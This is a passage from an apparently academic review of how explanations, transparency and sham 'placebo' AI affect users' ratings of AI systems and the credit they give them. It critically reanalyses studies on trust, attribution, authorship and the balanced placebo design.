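Trust is also an imperfect substitute for a performance rating. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's trust in individual predictions correlated at .87 with how accurate they thought those predictions were, so the two can be very close. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations clearly raised a system's perceived reliability (p = .005) without clearly raising its perceived accuracy. The trust scores in the grading and dating studies may therefore be a weaker measure of how well people thought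 those systems performed than they appear to be.

### What this means for the hypothesis

The mood meter results support Kosch and colleagues' idea that more information helps users form a mental model. People who saw the colours generally had a clearer and more accurate idea of how the meter worked, while those who saw only the gauge often had a vague or mistaken one. But among people who agreed with the meter's score, those with the better mental model gave it lower ratings, so more disclosure does not reliably lead to higher ratings.

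A narrower version of the hypothesis survives, which is that expectations last if experience seems to confirm them. Someone who thinks a meter "picks up on my mood" will feel they are right whenever the gauge moves in roughly the right direction. If they know it scores every word, they will have an expectation about each one, and many of those expectations will fail if the system is mediocre. A rating may therefore stay highest when the user's mental model is right about the system's overall behaviour but too vague about the details to be contradicted by them.

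This matters for sham support, where the designer has to invent any workings that users see. Different kinds of transparency could move ratings in opposite directions. Explaining in general terms how a webcam helper reads stress could make it more convincing without giving users anything to contradict. Showing a live stress reading beside each puzzle would be riskier, because it might show "calm" to someone who was close to giving up.

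Hiding a system's workings can also lead people to give it credit, as when they thought the plain gauge understood context. This probably depends on the results looking right. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes people solving problems with an AI that made moves without explaining them. One person couldn't always tell whether it was helping, and another sometimes felt it was choosing wrong moves on purpose. These people had trouble giving the system credit because they couldn't see the purpose of its moves.

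There is little evidence that hiding an AI's workings makes users give it more credit on average. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), people who worked with an unexplained AI trusted its capabilities slightly more than people who saw more of its reasoning, but the difference wasn't significant. Even a reliable difference in trust wouldn't show whether people thought the AI had improved their own results. A writer might trust the mood meter less after seeing it misread "family", but still think the colours helped them notice how gloomy a draft had become.

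## What explanations after the fact do to ratings and results

Kosch and colleagues suggested that post-hoc explanations could raise performance ratings, but they didn't test the idea. An explanation could raise ratings in three quite different ways:

- It could help people do better, for example by showing them which of a system's suggestions to ignore. They would then have better results to rate.
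- It could help people notice real help, as when a tutoring program tells a pupil that it set more fractions because of earlier mistakes.
- It could persuade people just by being there, because a system that gives reasons seems competent.

To tell whether an explanation given after the fact improves users' results or only their ratings of the system, researchers need to measure both and also try the explanation on a system that does nothing.

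| What the explanation does | Results | Ratings of a system that helps | Ratings of sham support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people do better | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Helps people notice real help | No change | Rise | No change |
| Persuades by being there | No change | Rise | Rise |

All three raise ratings of a system that works, so comparing those ratings with and without explanations can't show why they rose.

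### What explanations contain

Most explanations of AI outputs contain one or more of four things. Feature weights show how much each piece of information pushed the system towards its answer, for example, how much a car's low mileage raised its estimated price. Examples show similar cases the system has processed. Confidence scores give the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Written reasons justify the answer in sentences, as a chatbot does.

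None of these explanations shows users how much better they will do with the system. Suppose a puzzle helper displays the message "You got a short word because you seemed stressed (90% confident)." The message includes the system's response, the cause and the probability that the user was stressed, but not whether the short word helped. That depends on how the user would have done with a longer word.

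A confidence score for an answer comes closest, because users can compare it with their own chance of being right. Following the system changes a user's chance of being right by the difference between the system's chance and their own. If the system is 70% likely to be right, a user with a 60% chance gains 10 points by following it, and a user with a 90% chance loses 20.

This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Many AI models, especially deep neural networks, give badly calibrated scores, according to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024). Suppose a system reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, and the user alone would be right 80% of the time. The user expects to gain 10 percentage points of accuracy by following the system but loses 10 instead.

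Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few studies have looked separately at how confidence scores affect people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh propose that the effect of a score depends on users' mental models, particularly on whether users realise that the AI can assess its own abilities. They have designed a game to test this. If they are right, knowing when to doubt a system's answers may matter more to users than knowing how it reaches them.

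### Reasons with nothing in them

The idea that an empty reason can persuade comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

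*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar study with a nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used the app to plan a diet for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. Ten of them saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her nutritional needs, and saw how certain it was of each recommendation.

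| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Felt it helped them achieve their goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations greatly increased trust and made the app feel about as transparent as detailed explanations did. They had less effect on the belief that the algorithm was helping, which is the measure closest to credit. The number of people who held that belief rose from four to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

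The app was a mock-up that calculated nothing, so the experiment compared a vague sham explanation with a specific one. Nine of the ten people given the specific explanation credited the app, compared with six of the ten given the vague one. This fits Kosch and colleagues' hypothesis if a definite idea of how a system works makes its benefits easier to believe in. But the groups were too small for this difference to be good evidence.

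The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. Three people who turned down the salad said they knew about this promise but didn't want to ignore the mother's tastes. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the promised benefit rather than the form of an explanation.

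Uninformative explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people watched a simulated AI label 40 pictures as cats or dogs with either 95% or 70% accuracy. Boxes on the pictures marked what the AI had supposedly used to decide. Some people saw boxes around features such as ears and whiskers, while others saw them around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The second group underestimated the AI's accuracy.

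The difference is probably that people could judge the boxes, whereas "Necessary for the algorithm" gives a reader nothing to disagree with. Anyone can see that a patch of carpet is a poor reason to call something a dog, and could reasonably worry that an AI relying on it would fail on new pictures.

Other experiments with misleading explanations have had mixed results. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and people tended to rely on their own intuitions. By contrast, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title. People may be easier to persuade about facts they can't check than about songs, about which they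 have their own opinions.

Explanations don't seem to make people trust a system that is obviously bad. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations made no difference to trust in a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, and they lowered trust in one that was right 97% of the time. The coloured words in the mood meter similarly lowered ratings among people who already agreed with its score.

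### Real explanations and longer ones

The study closest to Kosch and colleagues' suggestion is *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), which tested a system that offered hints based on people's facial expressions. People who also got explanations trusted the system much more (by 1.29 standard deviations, p = .014) and accepted more of its hints, though accepting more hints doesn't mean they did better. The p value is high for such a large difference, so each group probably had only about ten people.

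Two other studies of explanations and trust had opposite results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) dealt with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Explanations in the form of rules, pictures or sentences all increased trust compared with a baseline phase. However, scores also rose on the "propensity to trust" scale, which is meant to measure a person's general attitude to automation. There is no obvious reason why explaining one system should change that attitude, so part of the increase may have come from spending more time with the system or answering the same questions again.

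In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of what a software agent did lowered trust compared with no explanation. Shorter explanations of why the agent did one thing instead of another led to more trust than full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

With language models, whether an answer includes reasoning may matter more than how long the reasoning is. In the 2025 experiment with an AI that lacked a crucial piece of information, extensive reasoning raised agreement barely more than brief reasoning did. Neither could supply the missing information, so if the small difference between them was real, it seems to have come from persuasion.

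The wording of an answer also affects how much people believe it. A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that they judge it better when answers include phrases expressing uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). When people are overconfident in a system, an explanation that lowers their rating of it can be an improvement.

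### Did transparency help sleep specialists?

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* measured how well eight specialists marked awakenings, a task that matters for diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. The specialists used an AI either from the start or to check scoring they had already finished. An opaque version only suggested where the awakenings were, while a transparent version also showed its confidence and the parts of the signals that had most influenced each suggestion. The specialists trusted the transparent version more.

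The researchers compared the versions using the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of marked awakenings that are real, with recall, the share of real awakenings that the scorer marks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then divided each person's F1 with the AI by the F1 of the AI working alone. This relative F1 was about 18% higher on average with the transparent version (p = .039). The advantage was about 30% when people used the AI to check finished work, but much smaller and not statistically significant when they used it from the start.

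| | Average F1, person with AI | F1, AI alone | Relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, checking finished work | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Opaque, checking finished work | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Opaque, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Most of the 18% comes from the AI's own scores. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI alone scored lower on the two recordings used for the transparent version. Averaged over both ways of using the AI, people's F1 was only about 3% higher with transparency. The AI's own F1 was about 15% higher on the recordings used for the opaque version. Multiplying the two differences gives the 18% (1.03 × 1.15 ≈ 1.18).

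The researchers used the ratio to correct for differences between recordings. The correction works if people's scores rise and fall in proportion to the AI's, but experts also rely on their own judgement. Someone who scored 0.56 on every recording would have a relative F1 of about 0.86 in the transparent conditions and 0.75 in the opaque ones, so transparency would appear to have improved performance by 15% when it had no effect. The researchers warn that a high ratio shows that people stayed close to the AI's suggestions, not necessarily that they were accurate.

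The comparison is fairer for the people who checked finished work, because they scored the same recording with and without the AI. Their accuracy in counting awakenings, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with the transparent version and from 0.73 to 0.78 with the opaque one. The larger gain with the transparent version is promising, but with eight people, neither increase was statistically significant.

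Whether the AI helped depends on whose labels define an awakening. Measured against the clinic's original labels, people's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when they used the AI to check their work (p = .012). Measured against a consensus of human scorers, it stayed at 0.57. The clinic's labels favour the AI because it was trained on labels of that kind. The consensus includes the participants' own unaided scores, so it favours unaided scoring.

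The ratings were much clearer. On ten-point scales, participants gave the transparent version 9.0 for usefulness and the opaque one 7.4. They also found its suggestions easier to check (8.8 versus 7.8) and enjoyed using it more (9.0 versus 7.0). All eight said the explanations helped them check suggestions.

Some of this may have come from noticing real help. One participant remembered missing a leg movement that the AI had correctly spotted. But people's impressions weren't always reliable. One said that work went "much faster" with the transparent version, but that person was faster with it only when using the AI from the start, and took about twice as long with that version when checking finished work. Across the group, the transparent version took about twice as long in both cases. The participant who thought the AI had marked 95% of awakenings correctly had the group's lowest F1 score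 against the consensus, both with and without the AI's help.

The study therefore gives good evidence that these eight people preferred the transparent version, but only weak evidence that this version improved their work. They rated both versions at the end, knowing which was which, so the difference in ratings may also reflect a belief that AI systems should provide explanations.

### Showing people the model in advance

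A much larger experiment found at most a small effect on results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, with an AI model available to help. The model added up separate contributions from the time, the temperature and four other features, so a few simple graphs could show everything it did. About half the participants saw these graphs.

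People who had seen the graphs made predictions that were off by 108.8 bikes on average, compared with 115.9 for people who hadn't (p = .09). The researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect this small. Transparency is therefore unlikely to have made a large difference here, but the result doesn't show that it is useless.

The graphs may have taught people about bike rentals instead of helping them use the model better. People who chose not to use the model never saw its predictions, but they could still remember from the graphs how much the weather affected rentals. If so, a printed guide to bike rentals might have worked just as well.

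In two of the three versions of the task, people chose between using the model and predicting alone. The graphs barely affected this choice, with 63.9% of people who had seen them using the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = .72). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising use from 51.1% to 73.9% and cutting the average error from 128.3 bikes to 109.5. The model's own average error was about 80 bikes, so most people did better by relying on it more.

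The study is only indirect evidence about post-hoc explanations. People saw the graphs once, before making any predictions, and got no explanations of individual predictions. They chose whether to use the model before trying it, so their choice reflects what they expected of it. The researchers didn't report how people rated the model or their own performance afterwards.

### Trusting an AI that makes things worse

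Relying more on an AI helps only if the AI is better than its user. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that was no better than its users. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw feature weights for each piece of advice. The researchers didn't tell participants which answers were correct.

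On the AI's advice, people changed an average of 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so they had about 0.4 fewer right answers than they would have had without it.

People who found the AI more transparent followed its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The two effects were almost identical (standardised estimates of .174 and .173). The researchers conclude that transparency increases reliance more readily than it helps people correct their beliefs.

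They explain the harmful part with a statistical model in which transparency has opposing effects. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed less bad advice (−.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following more bad advice (+.428 combined). The total effect of transparency is therefore +.173, or more bad advice followed.

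That account is plausible, but it rests on perceptions that the researchers measured after the task. People who had already decided to follow the AI may have told themselves afterwards that they understood and trusted it. The researchers randomized only whether people saw feature weights, which had much weaker effects. Seeing the weights made the AI feel more transparent (r = .23). Its correlations with trust in the AI's competence (.10), following good advice (.04) and following bad advice (.11) were all below the threshold for statistical significance, which is about .14 in a sample of 200.

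The study is more convincing as evidence that users' ratings can fail to reflect how well an AI performs. Perceived transparency and perceived competence correlated at .77, although the AI's advice was no better than chance. People who rated it as more competent also tended to have followed more of its bad advice (a correlation of .26). They received no feedback, so they could not find out that the advice was bad.

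### When a higher rating is evidence of a better system

A high rating is evidence that a system helps only to the extent that users would be less likely to rate a useless system highly. Suppose that, without explanations, 60% of users rate a helpful system highly and 30% rate a useless one highly. A high rating then doubles the odds that the system helps.

Now suppose that explanations raise the figure for the helpful system to 80%. If they do so by helping people notice real help, the figure for the useless system stays at 30%, and a high rating multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If they persuade people whether or not the system helps, the figure for the useless system might rise to 60%, and a high rating multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The helpful system gets the same higher ratings in both cases, but in the second case ratings have become less informative.

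A rise in ratings is therefore better evidence if it disappears when the same style of explanation comes with sham support. Eiband and colleagues recommend the simpler check of comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This rules out the effect of merely giving a reason, but not the effect of a specific, false explanation, which may be more persuasive than an empty one, as the nutrition app suggests.

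Users also need some way to see how well they did. A player who knows the answer to each puzzle can at least notice repeated failures, but someone valuing cars without feedback can judge the AI only by how sensible its reasons seem. If explanations help people notice when the AI helped, ratings should rise most among those whose results it improved most. If ratings rise just as much among people whose results it made worse, that is evidence that the explanations persuade people the AI helped whether or not it did.

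## Whether credit goes to the system or to oneself

Someone who believes a session went well may credit the system, their own ability, practice or effort, or easy puzzles. Psychologists call this judgement causal attribution. Bernard Weiner's scheme from the 1970s sorts causes by whether they lie inside the person and whether they last. Ability is internal and lasting, effort is internal and changeable, task difficulty is external and lasting, and luck is external and changeable. An adaptive system fits the scheme badly because it changes the difficulty in response to the person. A player who says "I got easy words" may be crediting the system without naming it.

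According to Harold Kelley's discounting principle, from the same period, people give a cause less weight when they can see other plausible causes. The participant in the mouse study who wondered about practice was discounting the AI. Conversely, an "AI" label gives people a reason to discount their own practice.

People can't always divide a result between its causes. Suppose a player solves 10 puzzles with neither a helper nor extra effort, 11 with either one alone, and 15 with both. Taking away the helper would lower the total by four, and so would taking away the extra effort, but together they added only five. There is therefore no single right answer to what share of the success belongs to the helper, though we can still say that the same player, trying just as hard, would have solved 11 puzzles without it.

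### Taking credit and passing on blame

The self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on someone or something else. It may protect people's self-esteem. Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that it could also arise without that motive, because people intend to succeed and so see success as the result of what they did. Under either explanation, users would be expected to take credit for good results and blame the system for bad ones. People who thought they had done well would then give sham support little credit.

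Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass studied the bias in *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998) by having people work with a computer whose style either matched their own personality or did not. People were more likely to credit a similar computer for success and less likely to blame it for failure. In *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), Moon found a similar effect when consumers had already exchanged personal information with the computer helping them. A system's manner can therefore affect how much credit it gets, even if it is no more helpful than a system people like less.

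In these experiments, people knew whether the results were good or bad. In most studies of sham support, people finish without learning their score, so they have no clear success to claim or failure to explain away. The self-serving bias also varies when outcomes are known. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites research in which people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes between human and AI but to blame bad ones on a single party, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. When the social media feed studied by Vaccaro and colleagues worked badly, users often blamed themselves. The bias is real, but it is too inconsistent to predict who will get the credit in a given study.

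### Help that feels like one's own action

Users can credit a system rather than their own skill only if they notice the system. Help that blends into their own movements or thoughts is hard to notice.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. In *I Did That!* (2012), David Coyle and colleagues measured it through intentional binding, the tendency for a deliberate action and its result to seem closer together in time than they were. People moved a cursor to targets while the computer helped them to varying degrees. They kept their sense of agency when the help was mild, but lost some of it when the computer steered more.

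Wen Wen and colleagues (2015) found that a computer's help could increase people's feeling of control. People used keys to steer a moving dot to a target. In one condition, the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way. People performed better and felt more in control, even though the computer carried out fewer of their commands.

The two results are compatible if people judge control partly by whether things turn out as they intended. A filter that removes only mistakes brings the outcome closer to what the person intended, while strong steering may move the cursor in ways they didn't plan. But the experiments also used different tasks and measures, so this is only a plausible reading. Feeling in control is also different from taking credit, so neither result measures credit. For example, a driver can feel fully in control of a car while knowing that the power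 steering supplies most of the force.

People can make the same mistake about knowledge. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), Adrian Ward reported eight experiments on answering general knowledge questions. People who had looked up answers on Google became more confident in their own memory, and predicted higher scores for themselves on a later test without the internet than people who had relied on memory did. Ward attributes this to search being so quick and unobtrusive that people lose track of where their knowledge ends. The effect may not require looking anything up. *Too humble for words* describes evidence that people rate their unaided ability to answer questions more highly merely because the internet is available, and think they can explain a natural phenomenon better when they hear that experts understand it.

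AI chatbots may encourage the same confusion. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check how well they are doing. But a chatbot is easier to notice than a filter on key presses, because the user has to write to it and read its reply.

### Estimating scores with and without ChatGPT

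Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to estimate their score with an AI and the score they would have had without it. In their first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the US law school entrance test. They had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per question, and nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers took the average score without AI from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions.

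| Questions right out of 20 | Actual average | Users' estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.45 (earlier sample) | 11.61 |
| Gain | 3.53 | 4.89 |

Users overestimated their score by about three and a half points. It would be easy to read all of that as too much faith in AI, but they also overestimated what they could have done alone:

credited gain − actual gain = (16.50 − 12.98) − (11.61 − 9.45) = 3.52 − 2.16 = 1.36

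Users credited ChatGPT with about 1.4 questions too many, and the rest of the overestimate of their scores reflects confidence in their own reasoning. The two samples may have differed in ability, which would change that figure, but users would still have greatly overestimated their scores.

People still believed in the gain after using ChatGPT. They had expected it to add 4.3 questions to their scores, and afterwards they thought it had added 4.9. Their estimate of their own unaided ability hardly changed, from 11.64 to 11.61. They also thought that ChatGPT working alone would have done at least as well as they had done with it, although the exact average for this question means little because some people entered impossible scores above 20. These users gave the AI credit for the improvement and claimed none for their own part in the collaboration, which doesn't look like a self-serving bias.

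People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21). The correlation is weak and relies on self-reported knowledge, but it doesn't support the idea that understanding AI better in general leads people to assign credit more accurately.

In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited a new group to work without AI and promised everyone a bonus for accurate estimates. The unaided group answered an average of 9.71 questions correctly but estimated 13.62, while the AI group answered 13.31 correctly but estimated 17.13. Both groups overestimated by just under four questions. ChatGPT raised average scores by 3.6 and average estimates by almost the same amount, 3.5. This comparison doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

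In the first study, people who had just used ChatGPT thought they would have solved 11.6 questions without it, whereas the unaided group in the other study thought they had solved 13.6. Had the ChatGPT users also guessed 13.6, they would have credited it with 2.9 questions, fewer than it added. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different incentives, but it shows how much credit depends on a score that users have to imagine. The result also differs from what Ward found with Google, perhaps because people who have to consult a chatbot for every question are unlikely to forget that they are using it.

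People can also underestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group guessed too low on average. The group with no AI guessed 0.93 questions too low and the group with ordinary AI help 0.53 too low, but the five groups' errors did not differ significantly (p = .219).

The direction of the error also depends on how good the AI is. The 2024 version of ChatGPT that Fernandes and colleagues used got 13.65 questions right on its own. If a stronger model had raised users' scores to 19, their same estimate of 16.50 would have been too low, and many users would have given the model too little credit.

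### Forgetting whose idea it was

Credit can also change after the work is finished. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they used a chatbot and had to copy its text. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

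| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correctly remembered the idea's source | Correctly remembered the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written up an AI idea in their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. When the AI had written up their idea, they credited the AI with it 36% of the time. Averaged over sentences written by the person and by the AI, people claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas, roughly twice the share of their own ideas that they credited to the AI (about 22%).

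People seem to have inferred the source from the wording in front of them. More than half said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. They could see the sentence on the screen but not the original idea, so they tended to credit the idea to whoever had written the sentence. People who wrongly claimed an AI idea were about as confident as those who remembered correctly.

The size of the effect is partly due to the test. Participants were asked whether they had used "AI support", and someone who had given the chatbot their own suggestion could reasonably remember the idea as theirs. Outside an experiment, people may also have notes or a chat history to consult. But the finding matters for any study in which people assign credit days later, because by then they may be judging the style of the finished work.

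Some of an AI's influence doesn't appear in the wording of a text. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that methods for tracing who wrote which words miss how an AI affects what people are trying to produce. An AI that asks "Should it be suitable for children?" can change a whole story without adding a word to it. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), findings from this kind of tracing suggest that an AI has limited influence on a project's overall direction and more on small decisions, which users don't always recognise. Users who miss this influence would give the AI too little credit even if they remembered every sentence it wrote.

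### Signing the AI's work

People sometimes know what an AI contributed and still don't credit it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards from New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited an AI draft for another, chose between three AI texts for a third and accepted an AI text unchanged for a fourth. They tended to say that the three AI postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven people mentioned the AI when filling in the author's name.

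In a second study, 96 people received a postcard supposedly written by an AI and another supposedly written by a person called Sasha, though an AI had written both. This time they chose the authors from a list, and 71 of them credited the AI. The studies differed in other ways, but the jump from under a quarter to almost three-quarters suggests that many people left out the AI in the first study because they didn't think of it when given an empty box for the author's name.

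Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit human ghostwriters more often than AI, since 79 of the 96 named a human. The evidence for this is unclear. They report a test statistic of 31.92, but with paired answers and a difference of eight people, it can't exceed 8. The p value could be anywhere from about .005 to .22, depending on how many people credited one ghostwriter and not the other.

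A survey by He, Houde and Weisz (2025), *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, provides better evidence for such a difference. They asked 155 employees of a technology company to imagine writing something with either an AI or a colleague, and to say who should be the author. On their scale, −3 means the user is the sole author, 0 means the two are equal authors and +3 means the partner is the sole author.

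| What the partner does | Colleague | AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 | < .001 |
| Adds new ideas | −0.79 | −1.03 | .09 |
| Writes half the text | −0.16 | −0.67 | < .001 |
| Writes all the text when asked | 2.47 | 1.85 | .001 |
| Writes all the text without being asked | 2.04 | 2.48 | not significant |

The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same work. It got more credit for writing a complete text unprompted than on request (p = .002). One participant explained that the AI would not have written anything without the user's drive. This causal argument is sound because the text needed both of them, but it also applies to a colleague who writes on request.

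Deciding whether an AI deserves authorship is different from judging how much it improved the work (the credited gain). Many participants in both papers regarded AI as a tool, and people don't usually list tools such as spellcheckers as authors. A person could therefore say that an AI deserves no byline but that the report would have been much worse without it. Leaving the AI's name off a postcard is weak evidence that the sender has forgotten or denied its help.

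### Moving the credit without moving the rating

Let P be the result that users think they achieved with a system, and U the result they think they would have achieved without it. The credited gain is then

C = P − U

A performance rating measures only P. Telling users what a system did can lower U without changing P, which shifts credit from the user to the system.

The owner of the mouse driver that smooths out jerky movements hits 18 of 20 small icons and credits her steady hand, so P and U are both 18 and the driver gets no credit. The driver then displays a message that it corrected five of her movements, and she decides that she would have hit only 13 icons without it. The credited gain rises from zero to five, but she still thinks she hit 18 and is just as pleased with the result. If the message is true, it has corrected an oversight, but a sham driver that did nothing could display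 the same message and get the same credit.

An explanation could therefore have a large effect on credit even in a study that finds no effect on ratings. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, the longer lesson on the writing tool didn't clearly change how people rated their cover letters, but it could still have changed how much of the letters' quality they credited to the tool.

Showing users a record of who did what may shift credit less than its designers expect. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) introduces Roop, an experimental image editor that links each part of a picture to the exchanges between user and AI that shaped it. The paper also reviews earlier research in which people judged creative contributions by originality, effort and who was in control, as well as by amount. A user who learns that the AI changed 70% of a picture may still feel that the other 30% made it good.

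### What the sham-support studies asked

Most experiments with sham support measure only something close to P. Participants rate how well they did, how hard the work was or how satisfied they were. Someone who gives a higher rating in the AI condition might credit the AI, but might also think that they had warmed up, concentrated harder or had an easier set of words. Credit depends on what participants believe, and they don't know that the only planned difference between conditions was the description.

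In the letter-recognition experiment by Kloft and colleagues, people estimated higher scores with the sham AI but did not clearly agree that it had improved their performance. Some may have attributed the difference to practice or the changing pace of the task, or they may have been reluctant to agree with a blunt statement they could not check. The estimates alone would have overstated how much credit participants were willing to give the AI.

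## Measuring credited gains against actual gains

Studies usually compare people who know they have a new system with people who have a plain version, so the difference they measure includes any placebo effect as well as the actual gain. Adding a third group, given sham support that it believes is real, separates the two. A fourth group, which has the working system without knowing it, also shows whether knowing about the system changes how much it helps.

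### Crossing the description with the function

Suppose a puzzle helper scrambles words in a way that keeps some neighbouring letters together, so that "night" appears as "ghtni" and not as "tgnih". Few people would notice. An experimenter switches the helper on for half the participants and, independently, tells half of them that an AI is making the puzzles easier to read. Everyone tries forty puzzles, with these invented results:

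| Average number of puzzles solved | Helper off | Helper on |
|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 24 | 29 |
| Told about the helper | 25 | 31 |

As before, R(f, b) is a group's average result, and f is 1 if the helper is on. Here b is 1 if the experimenter has told people about the helper, whether or not they believe it. The table gives four effects:

function, among people told about it = R(1,1) − R(0,1) = 31 − 25 = 6

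function, among people told nothing = R(1,0) − R(0,0) = 29 − 24 = 5

description, with the helper off = R(0,1) − R(0,0) = 25 − 24 = 1

description, with the helper on = R(1,1) − R(1,0) = 31 − 29 = 2

The usual comparison is R(1,1) − R(0,0), which gives 7. Of this, 1 comes from the description and 6 from the function among people who know about it. The same 7 also splits into 5 and 2, because the helper adds one more puzzle when people know about it, perhaps because they start looking for letters that belong together. This extra puzzle is the interaction between function and description:

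interaction = R(1,1) − R(0,1) − R(1,0) + R(0,0) = 1

A company should look at the 6 if it will advertise the helper, and at the 5 if it plans to build it in without telling users.

Suppose the experimenter asks the two groups who heard about the helper how many extra puzzles they solved because of it. People with the working helper say 9 on average, and people with the sham say 4.

over-credit = credited gain − actual gain

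working helper: 9 − 6 = 3

sham helper: 4 − 0 = 4

The sham group solved one extra puzzle because of the description, but the function contributed nothing, so all 4 count as over-credit. To match this definition, researchers have to ask participants, "How many would you have solved if the helper had been off and you hadn't known?" Someone who instead imagines never having heard of the helper is also removing the effect of the description.

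Asking both groups shows whether users can tell a working helper from a sham. In this example, people credit the working helper with 5 more puzzles than the sham, and it really adds 6, so they judge the difference quite well but credit even the sham with some gain. If both groups had said 6 instead, the group with the working helper would look perfectly accurate, even though users couldn't tell the two helpers apart.

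Psychologists have used this layout, known as the balanced placebo design, to study alcohol since the 1970s. They give some people vodka when they expect tonic water, and others tonic when they expect vodka. The design is rare in interface research. Kosch and colleagues searched a large archive of computing papers for placebos and found 27 relevant papers outside medicine. Only four compared a sham with a working system, which measures the actual gain. Eleven or twelve (their text and table disagree) compared a sham with a plain baseline, which measures the placebo effect. The others only mentioned placebo effects as a possible problem.

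A study large enough to show that a system works may be far too small to show whether belief in it affected the results. Suppose that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of six puzzles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-puzzle effect of the function, a study would need about 16 people per group. For the same chance of detecting the one-puzzle effect of the description, it would need about 565 per group, and for the one-puzzle interaction, about 1,130.

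### Shams and blinding

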